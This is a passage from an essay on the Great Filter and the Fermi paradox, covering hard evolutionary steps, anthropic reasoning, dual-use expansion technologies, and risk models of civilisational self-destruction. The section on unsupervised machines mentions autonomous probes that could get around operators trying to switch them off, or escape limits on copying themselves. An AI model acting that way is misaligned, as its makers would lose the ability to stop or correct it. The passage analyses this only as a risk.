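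Complex cells are a good test case because most lists of hard steps include them. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, compared the lengths of genes in 33,627 genomes and of proteins in 9,913 species. Among bacteria and other simple cells, species with longer genes have longer proteins. In species whose genes average more than about 1,500 units of DNA, proteins average about 500 amino acids however long the genes are. The extra length is DNA that does not code for protein but can help regulate the gene. Muro and colleagues suggest that evolution had reached a limit because longer useful proteins had become too hard to find, and that complex cells escaped it by regulating their genes in a new way. From the rate at which genes grew, they calculate that life first reached the threshold about 2.6 billion years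 ago, which is within the range of other researchers' dates for the emergence of complex cells.

Even if genes lengthen steadily, the evidence does not show that complex cells were only a matter of time. Bacteria have had as long to evolve as we have, and their genes are still below the threshold. Muro and colleagues also reconstructed the past from living species and treated evolution as a random walk, a simplification they acknowledge. Reaching a threshold also does not explain how one cell came to live permanently inside another, which is how most biologists think complex cells began. The earlier date makes little difference to the estimate of difficulty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even if complex cells appeared three billion years ago, the expected wait could still be more than a trillion years.

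### Why a dead Mars would be good news

A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence than any date. We would be here to look at Mars whether or not anything had ever lived there, so the selection effect that spoils the evidence from Earth doesn't apply. Bostrom hopes Mars turns out to be sterile. He argues that if life began twice in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the step that explains why we see no other civilizations. More complex Martian fossils would count against more of the past steps. Bacteria would therefore be bad news, something like a trilobite would be worse, and a vertebrate would be worse still, because the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

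Such a discovery would be strong evidence that life often starts on Mars-like planets. Suppose you begin by treating every power of ten as equally likely for the fraction of these planets on which life starts. If the only one you have examined had life of its own, you should become 90 per cent sure that the fraction is above one in ten.

The effect on our prospects depends on how hard the later steps might still be. We can return to the simplified case in which *b* is equally likely to be one or one in a million, and vary the maximum size of the past filter.

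| Largest possible past filter | Probability that *b* is one in a million, given the silence |
|---|---|
| Size 100 | 52% |
| Size 30 | 63% |
| Size 22 | 88% |

Unless life is discovered on Mars, the origin of life alone could account for a past filter of size up to 100. After such a discovery, the later steps would have to account for the whole past filter. With the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose, three later steps could reach a combined size of about 30, so finding Martian microbes would raise the gloomy probability from 52 to 63 per cent. That is bad news, but it would not make doom nearly certain. Finding Martian vertebrates would be much worse, because few past steps would be left to explain the silence.

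Rocks in Jezero Crater on Mars and a disputed signal from K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, have both raised hopes of finding life elsewhere. Neither should change the estimate much unless researchers can rule out a non-biological cause. Someone who thinks a find has a one in ten chance of being life that arose independently of life on Earth should raise the gloomy probability by about one percentage point, a tenth of the difference between 52 and 63 percent.

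Proof of past life in Jezero would not show that it arose independently of life on Earth. Hanson noted that life could have begun on either Earth or Mars and spread to the other, in which case we would know little more than before. To justify the full shift from 52 to 63 per cent, scientists would need to show that Martian organisms were built differently enough to rule out a common ancestor, and traces in very old rock may not preserve enough for that. Life on K2-18b would be much less likely to share an ancestor with ours, although Hanson considered microbes that drift between stars, so a confirmed signal there would justify nearly the full shift. It would count for somewhat less if astronomers had checked many other planets first and found nothing, and a gas that simple microbes can produce would be no evidence about the later steps.

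A large survey would settle more than either case. If the origin of life is hard, Mills and colleagues expect signs of life to be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is the obstacle, many planets should resemble the young Earth, with life but little oxygen, and few should resemble today's Earth. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets at every stage of Earth's history, with the older ones further along and signs of technology on some of the oldest.

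### Does our existence count as evidence?

So far, our existence has not counted as evidence, because observers would find themselves existing however rare they were. Under the self-indication assumption, which Olson and Ord applied, it does count. Your existence makes a possible world more likely in proportion to the number of observers in it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. If you know only this and that you are one of those created, then under the self-indication assumption heads is twice as likely as tails.

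The researcher Katja Grace applied the rule to the great filter. Her example has three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life, and we are at the middle stage. In every world only one planet reaches the last stage. The worlds differ in where the other two stop.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach the first stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage | Total |
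|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The three worlds start out equally likely. Because we exist, we weight each world by its total population, which gives odds of 3:5:7. We know that we are at the middle stage, which holds a third of the population in the world with the earliest filter, a fifth in the world with the next earliest, and three sevenths in the world where the filter is still to come. Multiplying the odds by these shares gives 1:1:3, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the filter lies ahead.

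The example uses three planets only for convenience. With a billion planets in each world, the odds would be one to one to a billion. Someone who started at a million to one against a late filter would end at a thousand to one in favour of it. Hanson's doubts that any social failure could be reliable enough would hardly matter against a factor of a billion.

Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in whichever world is real, without favouring worlds that have more of them. Heads and tails then remain equally likely in the coin example. In Grace's worlds, only the share of observers at our stage matters, and the probabilities come to about 35, 21 and 45 per cent. The future filter is still the likeliest, but by a much smaller margin.

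These figures also depend on which observers you count. If you count only those at humanity's stage, the three worlds remain equally likely and the argument disappears. If you count everyone, and the planet at the last stage goes on to hold trillions of times as many people as the others, the odds return to almost exactly 1:1:3. Finding ourselves so early would then be surprising in any of the worlds, but least surprising in the one with the most planets at our stage. The same reasoning underlies the doomsday argument of Richard Gott and John Leslie, who hold that we should not expect many more humans to come than have already lived. Hanson gave the doomsday argument little weight compared with the silence, because its force depends much more on other assumptions.

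Self-indication also has problems. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that it would overturn their result, since it nearly rules out very slow steps. They decline to adopt it because it would make us practically certain, without any astronomical observations, that the universe is enormous or infinite. It would also favour any bizarre theory with enough people in it, such as one in which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on other planes of existence. These consequences are hard to accept, but they do not show which step of the reasoning is wrong, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Anyone who accepts the rule should regard a large future filter as very likely. For those who reject it, the warning of such a filter ranges from none to equally strong, depending on whom they count as an observer.

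### Are we early?

If hard steps are real, we also need to explain why humanity appeared around a short-lived star, in a universe less than 14 billion years old. The chance of completing the steps grows steeply with time, so planets that last longest should produce the most civilisations, and produce them late. A typical red dwarf, a small, dim star, burns for about a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if planets around such stars were as hospitable as Earth, they would produce between ten thousand and ten billion times as many successes.

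In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and colleagues explain why humans seem to have arrived early. In their model, some civilisations are "loud" (popularly, "grabby"), meaning that they expand, change the look of whatever they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Other civilisations can therefore arise on their own only until loud ones have filled space, so our date is early only compared with a future that has no room for newcomers.

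The model implies that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. We see none because they spread so fast that the light from their territory arrives only shortly before they do. This interpretation of the silence differs from the one Hanson gave in 1998. Expansion may be common across the universe, and we see an empty sky because people like us can exist only where these civilisations have not yet arrived.

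The size of the future filter depends on the chance that a quiet civilisation, one that has not expanded, ever becomes loud. Hanson and colleagues find that this chance must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that our Galaxy has ever had another quiet civilisation. That would be a future filter of at least size four. If the chance is higher, quiet civilisations are so rare that we have probably never had a neighbour. The model is compatible with both, so it supports a large future filter only if we already think that civilisations like ours are fairly common.

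The argument also rests on assumptions that are themselves in doubt. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, the chance of success no longer has to rise so steeply with time, and most of the puzzle disappears. The argument also treats our date as a random pick from the dates of all civilisations, including those in the far future, which again raises the question of whom to count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of why we do not live near a red dwarf, which is that something, perhaps violent flares, makes the planets there at least 10,000 times less hospitable than Earth. They expect climate models to be able to test this. If red dwarf planets prove hostile, humanity is much less early than it seems, and there is less need for a deadline to explain our date.

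## Why the means of expansion are also means of destruction

Neither the empty sky nor the fossil record can show what a future filter would be. One proposal is that civilisations destroy themselves with the technologies they need to expand. Settling other stars requires three abilities, each of which has a destructive use: concentrating a great deal of energy in one place, building machines that make more machines, and leaving those machines to run for centuries without instructions from home.

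### Concentrated energy

Starships have to be very fast, and the energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light, which would carry 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or about 11 kilotons of TNT. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, citing the political scientist Daniel Deudney, puts the energy of the Hiroshima bomb at 13 kilotons. Heavier and faster craft would carry far more energy than the probe.

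| Craft | At 1% of light speed | At 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg probe | 4.5 × 10¹³ J (11 kilotons) | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J (1.1 megatons) |
| 1,000-tonne ship | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ J (1,100 megatons) | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J (about 100,000 megatons) |

Even at the lower speed, every kilogram carries as much energy as a million kilograms of TNT. At the higher speed, the large ship has about as much energy as eight million Hiroshima bombs, or a rocky asteroid a kilometre across striking at 20 kilometres per second.

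But energy is destructive only when released quickly and in the wrong place. The small probe would probably burn up high in the atmosphere. An engine that took a year to accelerate it would give it only 1.4 megawatts on average, less than a large wind turbine produces. The large ship is a more serious weapon, but even if it accelerated hard enough for its crew to feel their normal weight, it would take 35 days to reach a tenth of light speed and would cover 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To ram the Earth at that speed, it would have to start from far beyond the planets, so only a civilisation that had already expanded beyond its home planet could use it this way.

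A starship's power source is dangerous long before the ship exists. Humanity has had fusion bombs for decades but still has no fusion rocket. Small probes don't need such a concentrated source. Ivliev calculates that a solar collector of one square kilometre could supply the small probe's energy within hours (about nine, if no energy were lost), so a civilisation could send out small probes without building a bomb. The same collector would need more than 10,000 years to power the large ship. A civilisation that wants heavy, fast ships therefore needs either enormous collectors or a fuel as concentrated as the one in Sagan's fusion starships.

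### Machines that copy themselves

Many proposals for settling the Galaxy rely on probes that build more probes from local rock. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers our Moon an ideal base for such a probe and thinks the probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials.

Copying is powerful because the copies make copies too. A one-kilogram machine that doubled fifty times would become about 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. In practice, a machine that needs refined metal and a reactor cannot build copies of itself from a forest, and shortages would stop it long before the fiftieth doubling. The hazard grows as designs get better at using whatever materials are around them, and a probe bound for an unknown planet needs that same improvement.

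The physicist Freeman Dyson warned in 1972 that self-replicating machines could spread through the Galaxy like a cancer. Ivliev cites a similar warning from Sagan and Newman, who thought that advanced civilisations might avoid building them, but he replies that expansion doesn't require unlimited copying. His probes would repair themselves, scavenge, carry spare parts and make only two or three successors each. About 10,000 initial probes, launched one a year, and their successors would reach between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. Their makers would keep the authority to shut any of them down.

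This authority would be weak at a distance. A shutdown order would take 100 years to reach a probe 100 light years away, and the probe would then have to obey it. If one copy in a million lost its limit on copying through damage or a copying error, a population of a billion would include a thousand that could multiply freely. Hanson's rule that whatever reproduces most ends up dominating applies to these machines as well as to living things. Such limits would reduce the danger, but they would have to hold for millions of years.

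Ellery argues that civilisations with no knowledge of one another face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. He thinks this favours "Berserker" machines, which destroy any rival they find. Hanson saw no reason why predatory probes would leave the sky looking empty. If colonising takes little effort, such probes do better by settling the systems they visit, because this produces more probes and denies resources to competitors. The same objection applies to machines that escape control by accident, because their spread between stars is itself a visible expansion. A self-copying machine would leave the sky silent only if it destroyed its makers at home and then stopped.

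### Machines that act without supervision

The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a probe there would wait over eight years for an answer to any question it sent home. It would have to find materials, repair damage and deal with surprises by itself. Ivliev therefore places the threshold for expansion at what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, an industrial system beyond the home planet that maintains and extends itself with little help from living beings. He believes that probes would then be so cheap and useful that at least one civilisation would send them. Since we have found none, he concludes that old, stable civilisations within reach of us probably never built such an industry.

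A machine that could do all this would also be hard to stop. The skills it needed to cope with a broken part or a lost signal would also help it get around an operator who tried to switch it off. Ellery accepts that a self-copying probe needs a capable AI and that an advanced AI might compete with humanity for physical resources, so he wants its makers to limit its ability to do harm. But they could test those limits only near home, before the probe faced the conditions it was built for.

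Expansion is harder to separate from the danger of autonomous machines than from the danger of high energy use. A civilisation can use less energy by sending slower ships, but their machines must then run alone for longer. At one per cent of light speed, the trip to the nearest star takes more than 400 years.

### Why the power to destroy tends to come first

A civilisation would be less vulnerable to dangerous technology if it could spread beyond its home planet before developing that technology. The ordering claim is that it usually can't, because wrecking a civilisation on one planet is easier than building a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere.

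A self-sufficient settlement has to make its own air, food, medicines, computer chips and spare parts, and losing any of these could destroy it. An attacker needs to break only one thing the home planet cannot do without, using a weapon that has to work only once and travel no farther than halfway round the planet. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that complexity helps attackers and hinders defenders, and that this imbalance becomes catastrophic as the effects of an attack grow.

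Human history fits the claim so far. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, on a rocket that Soviet engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and the first people landed on the Moon in 1969. As of October 2026, 81 years after the bomb, every space station has depended on supplies from Earth, and there are no settlements beyond Earth.

*Avoiding the “Great Filter”* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) dates humanity's capacity for self-annihilation to 1945. That is too early, since a handful of bombs the size of Hiroshima's could not have ended civilisation, and arsenals that plausibly could came later. But counting from 1960 only shortens the gap from 81 years to 66, and the gap is still growing.

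One history is weak support for a general law. If we began by assuming that the share of civilisations in which destruction comes first was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, then after seeing one such case we should give the next civilisation a two in three chance of following the same order. There would be only a 2 per cent chance that more than 99 in 100 civilisations follow it.

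Local conditions may also partly explain why humans built hydrogen bombs before settling other worlds. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and this share falls with time. On a planet whose uranium was two billion years older, it would be about 0.14 per cent, and a bomb would be much harder to make. A species with weaker gravity to escape, or with a second habitable world nearby, might settle another world before building hydrogen bombs.

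The case for a law therefore rests mainly on the fact that breaking is easier than building. This should hold for any civilisation made of many interdependent parts, which is a good reason to expect the order to be common. It does not show that anyone will use the power to destroy during the gap.

Ellery thinks self-copying machines may arrive before interstellar engines, which he expects to be practical within half a century. He wants to use the machines to industrialise space quickly. If he is right, the machines would both add a danger and shorten the time humanity spends confined to one planet.

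### *Dark Skies* and the asteroid problem

Deudney goes further than the ordering claim, arguing in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion would itself create new ways to destroy humanity, and that we should give up colonies and large structures in space for at least several centuries. Al Globus, who defends space settlement, lists the book's six threats in his reply in The Space Review, *Not so dark skies*: wars between worlds, attacks with asteroids, the weakening of arms treaties, a totalitarian government on Earth, new species descended from settlers, and dangers that nobody can foresee.

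According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also applies his argument to the great silence, suggesting that aliens either expanded into space and killed themselves or recognised the danger and stayed at home. This would explain the silence only if caution were almost universal and self-destruction came early. Hanson thought that a devastating war would probably have to happen before a species dispersed across its own solar system, unless its weapons could destroy its sun.

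Globus objects that Deudney blames space settlement for too much. *Dark Skies* counts nuclear missiles as space weapons because they pass through space on the way to their targets. Globus replies that the American space programme used such missiles only as its first launchers, and he compares Deudney's view to blaming the car industry for tanks. The use of missiles as early launchers supports Deudney, but it does not show that later settlement would make nuclear war more likely.

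Asteroid deflection is a good test case for the dispute because the same technique could save a planet or ruin it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to change its orbit around a larger asteroid. Jiang and colleagues cite the mission as an example of people using technology to protect themselves from a possible filter. Open Forum's *Planet wars* is more pessimistic about the mission and notes that Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" in 1964 as the ultimate deterrent. According to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Sagan popularized the worry that asteroid deflection could be used as a weapon in the 1990s.

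An attacker looking for an asteroid to steer into Earth would have far more to choose from than a defender would ever need to deflect. A circle with the radius of the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc, so for every asteroid on course to hit us, we should expect thousands to pass closer than the Moon.

Globus answers that hitting the Earth is much harder than missing it. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a defender only has to make an asteroid a few minutes early or late. An attacker has to predict how the rock will respond to a push, which depends on its composition, and then allow for years of slight pressure from sunlight. Astronomers who track asteroids would probably notice the new course in time to change it back. Nuclear weapons already exist and are easier to aim and hide.

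This argument is convincing when applied to a government that wants to win a war. Someone who wanted to kill everyone might not mind waiting decades for the impact, but would still have to deceive the trackers. Globus proposes several independent tracking organisations to make that very difficult. With such safeguards, deflection looks more protective than dangerous. Space technology also helps governments monitor treaties. Globus adds that settlers could repopulate the Earth after a disaster, though only if the disaster did not reach them too.

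### Does the urge to expand lead to war?

Another explanation is that the species that build the technology are at fault. Jiang and colleagues argue that people soon use nearly every great discovery for destruction, and that faster progress makes the eventual fall more severe. They attribute the problem to immaturity, including tribal conflict and a preference for quick results. However, they don't measure progress or severity, and some of their own examples count against their argument, such as the rapid development of vaccines and the farming technology that helped avert predicted famines.

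They also expect that a civilisation would almost certainly have passed the filter once it reached "Type I", when it commands the energy available on its planet. The lower of Ivliev's figures for such a civilisation is 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate, it would use as much energy every half day as the thousand-tonne ship carries at a tenth of light speed. If progress makes the fall more severe, it is hard to see why reaching this level would make anyone safe.

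In *Potential incompatibility of inherited behavior patterns with civilization* (2024), the palaeobiologist Olev Vinn proposes a cause of self-destruction that could affect every intelligent species. Evolution shapes behaviour for a natural habitat, and some of that behaviour may be disastrous in a technological civilisation. The drive for power over others and for control of energy helped our ancestors survive, but it now encourages war and overconsumption. In *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns* (2025), Vinn adds that curiosity may lead people to use dangerous technologies too soon. He suggests that civilisations that fail to solve the problem may die out soon after developing advanced technology.

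Natural selection probably produces competitive creatures on other planets too, so competitive drives are a plausible source of risk. But Vinn doesn't estimate how often these drives are fatal, and he acknowledges that humans are also exceptionally cooperative. His remedies include education, AI systems that guide society, and genetic changes to human behaviour within 50 to 100 years. The last two would themselves require powerful technologies, built by people who still have these drives.

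If the drive to expand were the same as the drive to fight, this could explain much of the Galaxy's silence. Species driven to settle the Galaxy would tend to destroy themselves, leaving mostly those that stay at home. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis held a version of this view, in which only civilisations that overcame their desire for material growth would last.

Hanson's essay argued against the idea that the habits of mind behind expansion also lead to extinction, though some summaries credit him with it. He accepted that groups tend to colonise more and fight more while they are temporarily powerful. But he knew of no correlation between colonising and fighting after allowing for that power, and no theoretical reason to expect one. A rich empire can afford both settlers and soldiers, so the two will often appear together in history even if the urges to colonise and to fight don't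 strengthen each other.

Hanson added that competitive populations have good reason to fill empty niches and to avoid wars with severe consequences. Crabgrass spreads across a lawn without any aggressive purpose.

Hanson cited no study that measured the relationship, so it may still exist, but his argument means that Vinn and others cannot simply assume it does. The danger from shared technology remains even if Hanson is right, because it does not require the settlers to be aggressive. A peaceful crew can lose control of a self-copying machine, and anyone who learns how to power a starship can use the same energy for destruction.

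## How a small minority can decide the outcome

Hanson's point that a few willing settlers are enough to start an expansion also applies to destruction. If a few people have the means to end civilisation and are willing to use them, the restraint of billions of others makes little difference.

### Few settlers, few destroyers

A few settlers can fill the Galaxy only if they have the resources for the journey, other people let them go, and their settlement survives and sends out settlers of its own. A few destroyers can end civilisation only if they can obtain the weapon, nobody stops them in time, and the damage reaches everybody and lasts.

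The freedom that makes expansion likely also makes destruction possible. Hanson expected expansion only where people compete freely enough for many of them to hold unusual views and act on them. A government with enough control to catch every destroyer could probably also keep every settler at home.

The symmetry does not hold over repeated attempts. Others can try again after a colony dies out or an attack fails. But a single successful attack is enough to end colonising as well, whereas settlers need a long run of successes, because one successful colony still leaves most people on the home planet, exposed to the same dangers as before.

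However, evolution favours settlers over destroyers, because destroyers would leave no descendants. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also argues that societies tend to become more cooperative as their technology advances. If so, dangers that cooperation could avert, such as nuclear war or carbon dioxide pollution, cannot explain much of the great silence, because most advanced societies would avert them.

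This is a good reason to expect the average member of an advanced society to be careful, but a much weaker reason to expect every member to be. People differ in their genes, health and experience, and some will always be far from the average. Natural selection also cannot remove planet-ending behaviour, because nobody survives the first time it happens.

### From one actor's risk to a civilisation's lifetime

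Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, expressed the danger as a formula with two quantities. The first, E, is the number of capable actors, meaning people, groups, states or machines each able to end civilisation by its own decision. The second, the trigger rate P, is the yearly probability that a given capable actor sets off the catastrophe for any reason, including hatred, mental illness, incompetence and badly designed safeguards.

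Suppose that all capable actors have the same trigger rate and act independently. The chance that one of them gets through a year without triggering the catastrophe is 1 − P. The chance that all E of them do is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that this happens for y years in a row is:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the number of years after which a civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of having ended. To find it, we set C(y) to one half and take logarithms, which gives y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so:

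Median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The danger depends only on the product of the number of capable actors (E) and the trigger rate per actor (P), so multiplying either one by ten has the same effect.

Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. The median survival time is then at least 1,000 years if neither leader's trigger rate exceeds 0.035 per cent. But he expects biotechnology to increase E greatly, because a germ copies itself and spreads without heavy industry. To estimate by how much, he counted the people who might be able to use a dangerous genetic technique if somebody discovered one. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on "genetic techniques" published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 585,000 articles with some 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more.

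The table applies the formula to this number and to two others that Sotos considers.

| Capable actors (E) | P = 1 in 10 million | P = 1 in 100 million | P = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 years | 7,000 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 390 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 70 years | 700 years |

Sotos concludes that human civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how careful people are. With 180,000 capable actors, this is true for the first two trigger rates but not for one in a billion, which he calls optimistic. At that rate, his conclusion holds only if E is larger, which he says could happen if hospitals routinely wrote viruses to treat individual cancer patients. Some 200,000 hospitals might then employ a million people able to engineer a germ.

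A civilisation is also in danger well before its median survival time. The chance that it has ended reaches 1 per cent after about a seventieth of that time and 5 per cent after about a thirteenth. If the median is 39 years, those points come at about seven months and three years. Growth in E shortens the median. If the 180,000 capable actors increased by 2 per cent a year, the median would fall from 3,900 years to about 220, by which time there would be 14 million of them. Sotos leaves growth out of his main model because over long periods it leads to absurd numbers.

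If the number of actors (E) and the yearly chance that each one triggers a catastrophe (P) stay constant, a civilisation's chance of survival halves with every median survival time that passes. After 80 median survival times, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would remain. With a million actors and a yearly chance of one in a billion for each, that would take 56,000 years. Sotos therefore thinks biotechnology could account for the whole great filter, although his calculation assumes that E and P are the same for every civilisation.

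Sotos was generalising an earlier model from Cooper (2013). In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper argued that every species able to travel in space soon learns to redesign its own genetic chemistry, and then destroys itself when an individual designs a germ that kills everyone. According to Sotos, Cooper modelled a population of ten billion people, growing by 2 per cent a year, in which each person had a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. The population took 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counted as extinction.

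Cooper's 8,000 years is longer than decades or centuries, but it rests on far grimmer assumptions. They imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, which would give a median survival time of six hours in Sotos's formula. Cooper's civilisation lasts longer because a single attack does not necessarily end it. If each attack halves the remaining population, and the number of attackers shrinks in proportion, ten billion people become about ten million within a year or so and a few hundred thousand within decades. Births would then roughly keep up with the killing. Humanity would stay at about that size for most of the 8,000 years, unable to build starships.

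### Eighteen people in 180,000

People do not all have the same trigger rate. Sotos notes that one can extend his model to groups with different rates by adding up the risk from each group. Suppose that 18 of the 180,000 capable actors, or one in 10,000, have a trigger rate of one in a thousand, and the rest have a rate of one in a billion.

| Group | Number | Trigger rate | Combined risk per year |
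|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 18 | 0.001 | 1.8% |
| Careful | 179,982 | 0.000000001 | 0.018% |
| Everyone | 180,000 | | 1.818% |

The 18 reckless actors account for 99 per cent of the danger, and the median survival time is about 38 years. Making all the careful actors perfectly safe would add less than five months to the median, while removing the 18 reckless actors would raise it to about 3,900 years.

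This also affects which civilisations reach the stars. If humanity needed another 200 years to build a settlement that could survive without Earth, its chance of lasting that long would be under 3 per cent with the 18 reckless actors and about 96 per cent without them.

The 18 might not look dangerous. Each would have only a 4 per cent chance of setting off the catastrophe over a 40-year career, so most would retire without having harmed anyone. A researcher who interviewed a thousand randomly chosen capable actors would also have a 90 per cent chance of meeting none of the 18, and might conclude that civilisation was a hundred times safer than it was.

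These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how trigger rates vary among biologists. But the example shows why evidence about typical scientists is of little use here. Sotos points out that a single person who acquired the skills in order to end civilisation would have a trigger rate of one, and the median survival time would fall to zero whatever everyone else did.

### The unilateralist's curse

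A capable actor with good intentions can also cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each independently estimates the action's net benefit. Their estimates are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the action goes ahead if even one member favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high.

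If each of N actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 64 per cent. Sotos uses the same calculation, but for a year instead of a single decision.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. If nineteen decide against it but one decides the benefits outweigh the harms, the whole planet cools. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

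The unilateralist's curse can also increase the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, when the action is publishing a dangerous discovery. In the late 1970s, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and printed the explanation, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Readers still lacked the materials to build a bomb, but a published method for making a dangerous germ might leave them with fewer obstacles.

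Actors who understand the problem can correct for it without communicating. Each should estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else who could take it has decided not to, and so should demand stronger evidence as the number of possible actors grows. Suppose an action does one unit of harm and estimates of its value are typically off by one unit. If four actors each follow their own estimate, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. If they use the threshold that Bostrom and colleagues calculate for a group of four, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse afflicts all agents, however rational. The objection is right, but the correction requires some idea of how many others could act, and people often don't know that or don't think to ask.

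*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that progress has often come from people acting without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it's not at all clear that deferring to the group would have improved history. Their examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have suppressed independent action too much. The objection is strong for ordinary discoveries and leaks, because a society can learn from the bad ones. It is much weaker when the first serious mistake would end civilisation, because no number of past successes would make up for that.

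The same arithmetic makes protection difficult when it needs everyone's agreement. If 20 states each have a 95 per cent chance of joining a ban, the chance that all of them join is 36 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, representing beneficial technologies. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban physics or confiscate glass, but the method would have leaked or other scientists would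 have rediscovered it. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people and states have a wide range of motives. A few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

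He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Whose choices matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | A few people with very unusual motives |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | A few leaders with ordinary motives |
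| 2b | Many actors gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than expected | Most people |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | Whoever first uses it, unaware of the danger |

The minority argument applies to Type 1. In Type 2a, E is small but incentives make P high, so the danger comes from what a normal leader would do in that position. In Type 2b, no single actor can cause the catastrophe, so a few reckless people would make no difference. Catching dangerous individuals would not prevent a Type 0 catastrophe either, because even careful, well-coordinated people would go ahead if they had not noticed the danger. Bostrom illustrates how a danger can go unnoticed with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had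 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

In Type 1, the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to devastate civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought such weapons. A Type 1 vulnerability can also exist when nobody can devastate civilisation alone, if bombs are so easy to make that hundreds of people each destroy a city. Sotos's formula omits this case because it assumes that one trigger is enough.

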